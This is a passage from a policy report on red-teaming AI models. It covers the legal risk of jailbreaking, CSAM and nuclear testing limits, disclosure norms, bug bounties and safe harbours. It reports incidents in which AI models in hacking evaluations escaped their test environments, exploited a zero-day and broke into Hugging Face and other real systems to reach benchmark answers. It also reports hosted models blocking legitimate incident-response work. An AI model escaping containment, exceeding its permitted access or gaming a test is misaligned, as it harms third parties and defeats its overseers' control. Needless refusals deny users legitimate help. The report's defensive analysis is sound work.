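No company or prosecutor is publicly known to have sued or charged a good-faith AI red-teamer over jailbreaking. The best evidence is from 2024, when supporters of the exemption had good reason to report any such case to the Copyright Office. Perlmutter found no concrete example in their evidence of a threat under section 1201, or of research abandoned because of it. OpenAI came closest to such an accusation in February 2024, when it alleged that the *New York Times* had "hacked" its products while gathering evidence for a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI made the claim in its defence and did not sue the *Times* over it.

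However, researchers had lost accounts. The jailbreaking study *Masterkey* left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Reid Southen, one of the researchers testing Midjourney for copyrighted images, opened two more accounts after the company banned him. He finished the project, but Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees. Boucher, an online trust and safety researcher, told the Copyright Office that a service had banned him for this kind of work.

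Perlmutter pointed to the many published studies of hosted models that had gone ahead without trouble. This evidence is biased, because research abandoned out of fear doesn't produce a paper. People who receive a threatening letter may also keep quiet about it. NTIA gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law deterred them, but those statements didn't identify particular projects.

Companies have sued people who study other kinds of online service. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for breach of contract and under the CFAA, after the nonprofit published critical research about the platform. A trial judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. The nonprofit still had to pay for a defence, and a single researcher facing that expense might have given in.

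In the United States, the fear of prosecution for ordinary jailbreaking seems greater than the risk. The fear of losing an account is realistic, and so is some concern about a civil lawsuit. British testers have more reason to worry about criminal law, because the Computer Misuse Act depends heavily on consent. A clear promise from the company not to sue would remove much of the doubt, but it wouldn't bind prosecutors.

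The table covers computer misuse, circumvention and fraud, but not claims for breach of a licence or terms of service. Each cell refers to US law unless it names another country.

| Method | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the tester's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Low; in the UK, depends on what the company consented to | Almost none |
| Large numbers of automated requests | Low within the rate limit; higher if they disrupt the service | Almost none |
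| New account after a ban | Possible under the CFAA, and under fraud law if the tester lies; probably none under section 1201 | Doesn't arise |
| Extracting a hidden system prompt | Disputed under section 1201; unsettled under the CFAA and in Germany | Almost none |
| Copying a model through its answers | Low under the CFAA since *Van Buren* | Doesn't arise, as the tester has the weights |
| Fine-tuning away refusals | Low if the company offers fine-tuning | Almost none |
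| Breaking a login or encryption | High, including in the UK and Germany | Section 1201 may apply to an encrypted model |
| Making an agent enter other people's accounts or computers | High, including in the UK and Germany | High, because those computers belong to someone else |

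## What if the test material is itself illegal to hold or make?

A red-teamer who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be committing a crime, because making or possessing the images is illegal even if the purpose is to make the model safer. Asking a model about weapons is usually legal, but the information needed to check its answers may be classified or subject to export controls.

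### What US law forbids

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess CSAM. The definition covers images of real children, pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that look just like images of a real child. A separate law covers obscene images of children, including drawings, even if the child doesn't exist. These laws apply to images, so testing a text-only chatbot carries less legal risk, but other obscenity laws can apply to text.

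"Knowingly" refers to what the person knows about the material. A tester who tries to get such an image from a model and succeeds knows what they have made. A good motive isn't a defence, though it might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges.

The law has a narrow defence to possession for someone who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and shows them to nobody else. This might help a person who finds one image by accident, but it is little use in a large test. If a tester generated 10,000 images to check a model's filter for adult content, and one in 1,000 was illegal, they would have about ten illegal images.

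Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn notes in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) that the US Constitution limits prosecutions over computer-generated images. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show a child, partly because making them didn't involve abusing a child. But a tester can't safely rely on that ruling, because an image generator might reproduce a real child's face from its training data, and the Constitution doesn't protect the distribution of obscene images.

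Companies hold back from this testing because they and their staff could face charges. Outside testers could too, and they usually have no legal department to advise them. If an outsider's test of a hosted model succeeds, the company could also report them, because US companies must report apparent CSAM on their services to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police.

### Testing without making the images

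*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, acknowledges legal and ethical limits on what testers may generate. Companies therefore use indirect tests.

One method is to test separately whether a model can make sexual images of adults and whether it can make ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, so the developer might remove one of the abilities. These tests don't produce illegal images, but they can't show whether a safeguard against combining the two abilities would work.

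Another option is to check the training data against lists of known abuse images. Child-protection organisations with legal permission to handle the images turn each one into a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint, and share the hashes. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. With help from a Canadian child-protection centre, he identified more than 1,000 abuse images without having to look at them.

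Companies can also compare a model's *outputs* with these lists. This catches copies of known images, but a newly generated image usually has no match. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute calls the methods most companies have had to use indirect and imperfect.

### Pfefferkorn's proposal for a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to protect people who responsibly test models for CSAM. *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, in Tech Policy Press, describes her proposal as a federal safe harbour that would let technology companies test their models without fear of prosecution.

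She repeated the call in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Some countries banned Grok over the images, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which frightens companies away from testing.

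The Grok scandal is imperfect evidence for this. Fear of CSAM law may explain why a company didn't test for sexual images of children, but xAI could legally have tested whether Grok would make sexual images of adults who had agreed to take part.

According to Newser's summary of her article, Pfefferkorn compares the situation with computer security, where the Justice Department adopted its 2022 policy on good-faith research only after major hacks by Russian adversaries. That policy doesn't protect someone who has made an illegal image. Congress could write a law that blocked state as well as federal charges, which a similar Justice Department policy on CSAM could not do.

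In January 2026 Pfefferkorn was still asking Congress to hold hearings. A 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images, which differs from trying to make a model produce new ones. Both summaries of Pfefferkorn's proposal focus on companies testing their own models. Unless Congress wrote the protection more broadly, outside testers would still be at legal risk.

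### The UK's defence for authorised testers

British law has treated realistic computer-made images like photographs since 1994. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that a "pseudo-photograph" is any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Having a legitimate reason can be a defence to possessing one, but not to making one, which is what a tester does when a model produces the image.

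The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce CSAM. Ministers had already planned a defence for people who test models built to make abuse images, and in November 2025 they proposed a broader one. Hanson (2025) says in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords, that this defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

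Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations creating defences for people authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". These include investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether an ordinary product could create it.

Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers write regulations. Until Parliament approves those regulations and a minister authorises a particular tester, that tester has no more protection than before the Act.

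The Act doesn't limit authorisation to any type of tester, so a university could in principle qualify. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The government's memorandum adds that ministers could authorise their own officials. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

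Authorised testers may have to pay fees and follow strict conditions. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can make breaking its conditions an offence punishable by a fine. A minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). AISI is helping to design these safeguards to prevent leaks and protect the wellbeing of researchers who may see disturbing images.

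The defence can apply only to offences listed in section 112. In August 2026 the list included making and possessing indecent images of children. It did not include two new offences of possessing or publishing pornography that shows sex between relatives or sexual activity with someone under 16. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) says these offences took effect on 6 November and cover AI-generated images that seem to show real people. Unless ministers add the offences to the list, an authorised tester who produced such an image might have to argue that they had a legitimate reason for possessing it.

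### Do testers of open-weight models qualify?

Section 111 doesn't distinguish between open-weight and hosted models. An authorised charity could download an open-weight image generator and test it without involving the developer. But a researcher without authorisation couldn't legally make the same images, even on a computer with no internet connection.

Fine-tuning creates another risk. The Act contains a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning something, including software, made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and the offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models to make abuse images and won't criminalise AI developers.

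A tester who removes an image model's general safeguards might escape the offence, because they haven't adapted the model specifically to make abuse images. A tester who fine-tunes a model to find out how easily an offender could adapt it that way would face much greater legal risk. They would have a defence if they could prove to a court that they were working to prevent crime. Sharing the modified weights would add to the risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) includes researchers among the people who may face legal risk for providing a model.

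Open-weight models need this kind of testing because offenders can alter them after release. The UK government says offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. AISI warns that testing a base model before release can't fully prevent such misuse. If the authorised testers are mainly companies checking their own products, few people will be able to test the altered versions legally.

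### Nuclear, export-controlled and biological material

Nuclear weapons information can be secret in the United States even if no official has classified it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is *Restricted Data* from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. A chatbot's correct answer about weapon design could therefore count. It is unclear how far the government could apply the rule to someone who worked only from public sources. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

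Intent matters more here than with CSAM, because the most serious penalties for disclosing Restricted Data require an intent to harm the United States or reason to believe that harm will follow. The bigger obstacle for an outside tester is grading answers, because someone without a security clearance may not be able to tell a workable answer from a convincing mistake, and a cleared expert can't simply give them the correct one.

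*Export controls* apply to some unclassified technical data about weapons and to some civilian technology with military uses. Sending controlled data abroad, or showing it to a foreign colleague inside the United States, may require a licence. Published information and much basic university research are exempt, but a team that writes a private test with detailed expert answers may need legal advice before sharing it with all its members.

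*Biological materials* have separate rules. US laboratories must register before holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff who handle them must pass a government security check. These rules cover physical materials, including some genetic material, so they don't stop anyone from asking a chatbot about a virus, but they can affect a tester who wants to check in a laboratory whether the answer works. Testers can use harmless organisms instead, but then they have to judge whether the result would hold for a dangerous one.

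Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, is an example of how companies deal with secrecy. The NNSA began testing Claude models in a top-secret environment in 2024. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to help tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, at a classification level that allowed the company's safety staff to use it.

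Anthropic used the list of warning signs to build a classifier, which it reported in August 2025 was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. Its staff didn't need to know every secret behind the signs. Outsiders learned the score but couldn't check it against the list. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but this could help other large companies more than independent testers.

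### Named bodies or a wider defence?

The case for authorising only named bodies is strongest for CSAM. The images can show real children, including past victims of abuse, and a leak would harm them again. If anyone could claim to be testing a model, offenders would do so too, and the police would have to investigate their motives after the images had been made. Authorisation lets the government check a tester's security and staff support before testing starts. The government also argues in its memorandum that ministers can update authorisations quickly as technology and testers change.

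But a short list of testers could leave many models unchecked. A company may have little interest in testing a competitor's model, and a charity may lack people who can fine-tune one. Ministers could also refuse to authorise a critic or take months to decide, and Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorisations. Even those with permission to test might not do it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the UK plan but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

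A wider defence would be safer if it covered only accidents. The Internet Watch Foundation, or IWF (2025), says testers currently risk committing an offence if they inadvertently create criminal images. The law could protect testers, including independent researchers, who were running a lawful test, stopped when an illegal image appeared, and promptly reported it without keeping or sharing a copy.

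For deliberate tests, authorisation seems the better choice, provided universities and nonprofits can apply under published criteria. Authorised bodies could also run tests for people without authorisation. For example, a university team could send its method to an authorised charity, which would try it on an open-weight model in a secure room and return only the failure rate.

A similar arrangement could work for nuclear questions. Cleared experts could grade the answers and return scores that reveal nothing secret. A legal defence alone would help less here, because an outside tester would still not know which answers were right.

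## When do security concerns justify keeping test knowledge closed?

Most red-teaming material is legal to share, but companies keep much of it secret on security grounds. One argument is that a published attack works until someone fixes the fault. Another is that a published test set can end up in a model's training data, which makes the scores unreliable. A third is that people can learn how to cause harm from the details of a test. Each argument applies to different material, and some are much weaker for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

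### Attacks that still work

The company that runs a hosted model can usually block a jailbreak for every user at once, so publishing the method is most dangerous before the company has done so. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who favour the traditional computer security practice of giving a company a few months to fix a fault before publishing it.

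The value of such a delay depends on how soon attackers would find the jailbreak themselves. Secrecy can give the company time to fix the fault, but it is a poor substitute for a fix. If there is a 2 per cent chance each day that an attacker finds the jailbreak, for example, the chance that it stays secret through a 30-day repair is about 55 per cent. If the company never fixes it, the chance that it stays secret for a year is below 0.1 per cent.

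The rate of discovery is unknown, but some jailbreaks are easy to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI, claims to have had eleven jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 before another researcher's was reported in the news, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. The case for a delay is stronger for the best-defended models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because publishing a jailbreak for these models would save an attacker considerable work.

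Permanent secrecy about a fault in an open-weight model isn't justified, even though nobody can repair the copies already downloaded. Secrecy leaves the fault in place, and people who run the model need to know about it so they can add a filter or switch to another model. Attackers can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so a new jailbreak prompt gives them little they couldn't already get.

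There are two exceptions. The first is an attack on open models that also works on hosted ones, as the Carnegie Mellon team's strings did in 2023. It deserves the same delay as any other attack on a hosted model. The second is an easy way to defeat a tamper-resistant safeguard, which testers may find before the developer releases the weights. Keeping the method secret gives the developer a chance to strengthen the model or cancel the release, which it no longer has once the weights are out.

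### Test sets that lose their value

Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a test's questions, but a quarter of the questions were in its training data, with answers. If it gets all of those right and 60 per cent of the rest, it scores 70 per cent and beats a model that scored 65 per cent without having seen any of the questions. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, says that if every model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark, companies could be training on it. The models may also have become good at the task.

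Keeping a test private is harder with a hosted model, because running the test sends the questions to the company, and the tester has to trust the company not to train on them. A released copy of an open-weight model can't learn from a test published later unless someone fine-tunes it, so publishing a test can spoil it only for later models and modified copies.

This argument covers only the questions and answers in current use, not the method or the grading rules.

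### Details that teach misuse

A set of weapons questions can show readers which steps experts consider difficult, and expert answers would tell them how to carry out those steps. The danger comes from the questions and answers, so it is the same whether the tester used a hosted model or an open one.

Tests of hacking skill can be just as sensitive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished *zero-days*, software flaws unknown to the software's maker. He would have to buy knowledge of these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Publishing the finished test would show criminals flaws they could exploit. The test would become much safer once the makers had fixed their software,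 but no similar fix exists for a published method of growing a pathogen.

Open-weight models add one risk. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards could use a published test and grader to check whether the model now gives useful help with weapons. If they tried this on a hosted model, the company might notice. Detailed weapons questions, answers and graders should therefore stay closed for both kinds of model. An attacker would learn very little from failure rates, costs and general descriptions of the method.

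### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the models' full hacking ability, the company had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server. They found a zero-day vulnerability in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection. They then attacked Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold the solutions to ExploitGym.

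Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It found that the attackers had reached some internal datasets, but saw no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype and commissioned an outside review, which according to Fortune (2026) covered only 7 to 13 July.

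The attack happened because OpenAI ran capable models without safeguards in an environment they could escape from. Nobody had published a dangerous prompt or test set, so the attack is a reason for stricter containment, not for more secrecy about methods. It also suggests that models may obtain a test's answers even when testers withhold them.

### Anthropic stops and restarts outside cyber tests

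After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In one of them, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines.

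All three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, although Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it wasn't. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, using internet access the testers had deliberately given it.

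By 31 August, outside cyber tests of unreleased models had resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now expects of organisations that test these models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- They should normally run each test in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model.
- Before starting, they should have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and fix any weakness it finds.
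- They should check that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another route when a target is offline.
- Each prompt should state which systems the model may attack.
- A monitor should watch the run and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

These conditions seem reasonable given what had happened, and none of them requires testers to keep their findings secret. But meeting them takes staff and equipment, which a specialist company can probably provide more easily than a small university group. The conditions don't apply to people who test Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

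Nobody imposes similar conditions on tests of open-weight models. A university could give an agent built on Kimi K3 a hacking task without asking Moonshot AI, and a badly isolated agent could attack real systems as Claude did. Anthropic's list is public, so the university could follow it voluntarily.

### Cyber features for approved users

Access to the strongest cyber features had already become more restricted before the break-in. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because someone had found a jailbreak that unlocked help with hacking. Anthropic says it later tested the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones could find the same software flaws. It says every model it tried could also show how to exploit the one flaw for which Fable 5 had written an attack. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers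 nothing new, but Anthropic produced them itself and wanted its product back on sale.

In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos argued that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Dozens of security leaders warned that the policy could weaken the country's defences.

Fable 5 returned at the start of July. Anthropic says the model's classifiers will block penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work until it can better limit these uses to people it trusts. The classifiers also block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", which is wider than for earlier models. So a security team can't rely on Fable 5 to help attack its own network, even with its employer's permission.

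Companies give some approved users more access. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Anthropic opened its Mythos model to more than 150 organisations in June. OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

There is a good argument for such schemes, because a professional tester and a criminal may type exactly the same request and differ only in whether the target's owner has agreed. A classifier can't check that from the prompt alone, but a company can check who its customers are and what they do. The weakness is that approval has to come before an emergency, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme only after OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face.

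### Did safeguards get in the defenders' way?

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Hosted models blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company.

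Hugging Face's post didn't name the hosted models. Fortune (2026) later identified them as Anthropic's, and the newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for its investigation when the two companies made contact, but doesn't mention the refusals.

Anthropic's documentation makes the account more plausible. The company classes log analysis and incident response as harmless, and accepts that its safety margin will block some harmless work by mistake. Hugging Face seems to have run into that kind of error, although its post doesn't give the number of failed requests.

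In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter to his readers, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued from this case that open models make defence easier. His reasons were that a closed model had launched the attack, other closed models had failed to help, and an open one had succeeded. But OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards on the models that attacked, so the case doesn't show how a hosted model behaves with the safeguards customers get. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2, and it will handle attack commands for them too.

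Hugging Face itself was more cautious, saying its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised that, before an attack happens, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves.

### What the bug bounties require

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that unlock dangerous biological information. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* originally required testers to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biology questions without setting off its moderation system. The non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

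Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 and gives participants free access to a model for testing. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to discuss almost anything else, including jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit.

After the government cut off Fable 5, Anthropic also set up a separate channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this channel much more open than usual.

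| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic's cyber channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing a jailbreak after a fix | Barred under the GPT-5.5 terms | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
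| Telling other affected companies | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

Security concerns can justify parts of these confidentiality agreements. If the biology test questions became public, developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Jailbreaks also need to stay secret until they are fixed, but usually not afterward. If a jailbreak that one company has fixed still works on another company's model, the second company needs to know, and a strict agreement could stop the tester from telling them.

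Anthropic might defend its stricter rules for biology by arguing that software makers can fix a flaw, while dangerous biological knowledge stays dangerous. This is a good reason to withhold the model's answers, but a tester could describe a jailbreak that has been fixed without revealing those answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect the difference in rules has more to do with outside pressure, since the government's action gave Anthropic a strong reason to show it handled cyber reports well.

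### The case that jailbreak disclosure is broken

Testers who can't join a bounty programme, or won't sign its agreement, often have nowhere to report what they find. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that companies differ widely in whether they acknowledge flaws specific to AI.

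Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", gave them no way to describe the jailbreak method and no confirmation that anyone had received the report. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

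SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Companies also decide how serious a report is, often under rules they don't publish. They have a reason to rate jailbreaks as minor, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. That is possible, but it is a guess about motive, and reports would also go unanswered if a company had too few people to handle them.

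Much of their evidence comes from personal experience, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could gain from a larger role for outsiders. But the bounty terms support their complaint about secrecy. Such terms may also drive away the testers that the bounties need. Some testers post jailbreaks on social media instead. One user of the forum Hacker News said that signing the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty was "a lot to ask". Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak to criminals if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

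Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want testers to be free to inform governments and other affected companies. Companies would publish their grading rules and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals. These changes would keep the restrictions that security requires and remove most of the others. Testers would still need assurance that the company won't sue them, which a non-disclosure agreement doesn't provide.

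### A standard report and a place to send it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors, came out of a 2024 workshop on outside AI evaluation. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the workshop's participants called for standard reports of AI flaws, company programmes for disclosing them, and better infrastructure for passing them on. These flaws include biased or harmful behaviour as well as security holes.

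Before building a tool of their own, some of the same researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. They found little sign that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect them. A tester who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each.

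FLARE-AI replaces these with one form. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool rejects reports involving such material and directs the person to the proper authorities. Other reports require only six answers and can include up to 30. The tool turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests who should receive it. By default it keeps no copy, so it doesn't build up a store of unfixed flaws that an attacker could steal.

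The natural coordination centre is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon, which has handled software flaws since 1988. It takes a report, contacts every company affected, arranges a period of secrecy while they work on fixes, and then publishes a notice, so no single company can keep the flaw quiet indefinitely. CERT/CC helped build FLARE-AI, which connects to CERT/CC's reporting platform, among others.

Adoption is at an early stage. Longpre and colleagues consulted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and others, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports. But *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the version launched in July as a demo that delivered reports to only a few of them. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Anthropic's own cyber channel comes close to what the workshop asked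 for, but it covers only one kind of harm in one model.

### Who receives a report about an open-weight model?

Suppose a university team finds a prompt that gets an open-weight model to reveal private information from its training data. The developer can fix the problem in the next version. Companies that host the model can filter requests to their copies, and Hugging Face can warn people who visit the download page. But many people will already have the model on their own computers or in a product, sometimes modified and renamed, and no one has a list of these users.

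Only a public notice can reach these people. CERT/CC can issue one, along with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known software flaw. But the notice would also alert attackers, who may act faster than the owner of a forgotten copy.

The best approach is probably to tell the developer and the largest hosts first, give them a few weeks to add filters and prepare advice, and then publish a notice. The notice could list the affected versions and explain how to protect them without printing the prompt. A longer delay would help little, since the downloaded copies won't be repaired.

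FLARE-AI can send one report to several of these recipients, but it can't yet trace a flaw through a model's modified versions. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work.

### Sharing among companies

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and how to stop them. The agreement could spread fixes quickly without making the attacks public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to share information this way heavily and to disclose how much they do.

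Anthropic is developing its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The company has also promised selected government partners earlier access to future models that greatly advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026).

Sharing within a small group protects sensitive details, and members can agree on how to handle them. But it leaves out universities, independent testers, developers outside the group and small companies that build products on open-weight models. Some of these outsiders need the information more than the members do, because they have no large safety team to rediscover an attack or write a filter. The Forum could give them defensive material, such as examples for training filters, without sharing working jailbreaks for hosted models.

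Outside testers also contribute to this exchange without seeing the results. Someone who reports a jailbreak to one member under a non-disclosure agreement may never learn whether the company passed it to the others.

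## What would a safe harbour protect, and who offers one?

Many companies promise not to sue people who look for security holes in their systems and report them responsibly. Such a promise is a *legal safe harbour*. A *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to suspend a tester's account or block their access over good-faith research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make both promises and extend them from security holes to harmful and biased output. Its 23 authors drew on their own experience as testers. Midjourney banned the accounts of one of them, Reid Southen.

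### Seven companies' rules in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the rules of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven had a usage policy, and such policies generally forbid prompts meant to draw out harmful output, whatever the purpose. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described in any detail how they enforced their rules. None told users exactly why a prompt broke the rules, though Google and Inflection gave some general explanation. They found an appeals process for suspended users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

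Anthropic and Meta offered safe harbours only for security research. Both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every published rule and still not know whether the protection applied. Cohere's usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if the researcher immediately reported any forbidden output, but it contained no explicit legal promise.

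OpenAI came closest to a full legal safe harbour. In January 2024, after reading a draft of "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", it extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The paper says it was still unclear which activities this covered. The research team had emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy, but got no reply.

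### Suspended accounts and abandoned research

The paper reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check how many cases there were or what the researchers had done.

A suspension can disrupt more than one project, because a researcher may need the same account for other work. Replacing the account can be difficult if the company blocks their credit card and email address. Lost subscription fees can quickly reach hundreds of dollars.

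The evidence that fear stops research is weaker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* draws it from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who said that many researchers wait for someone else to test a system first and then copy what that person did. Some choose milder attacks, or test text instead of more shocking images. Others share their findings only with close contacts, which keeps evaluation knowledge within small groups outside the companies too. In a talk on the paper, Longpre added that some researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

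The paper acknowledges that its evidence comes only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the paper also argues for a change in company policy, and it doesn't count abandoned projects. As a parallel from social media, it cites a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

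### Two promises and their conditions

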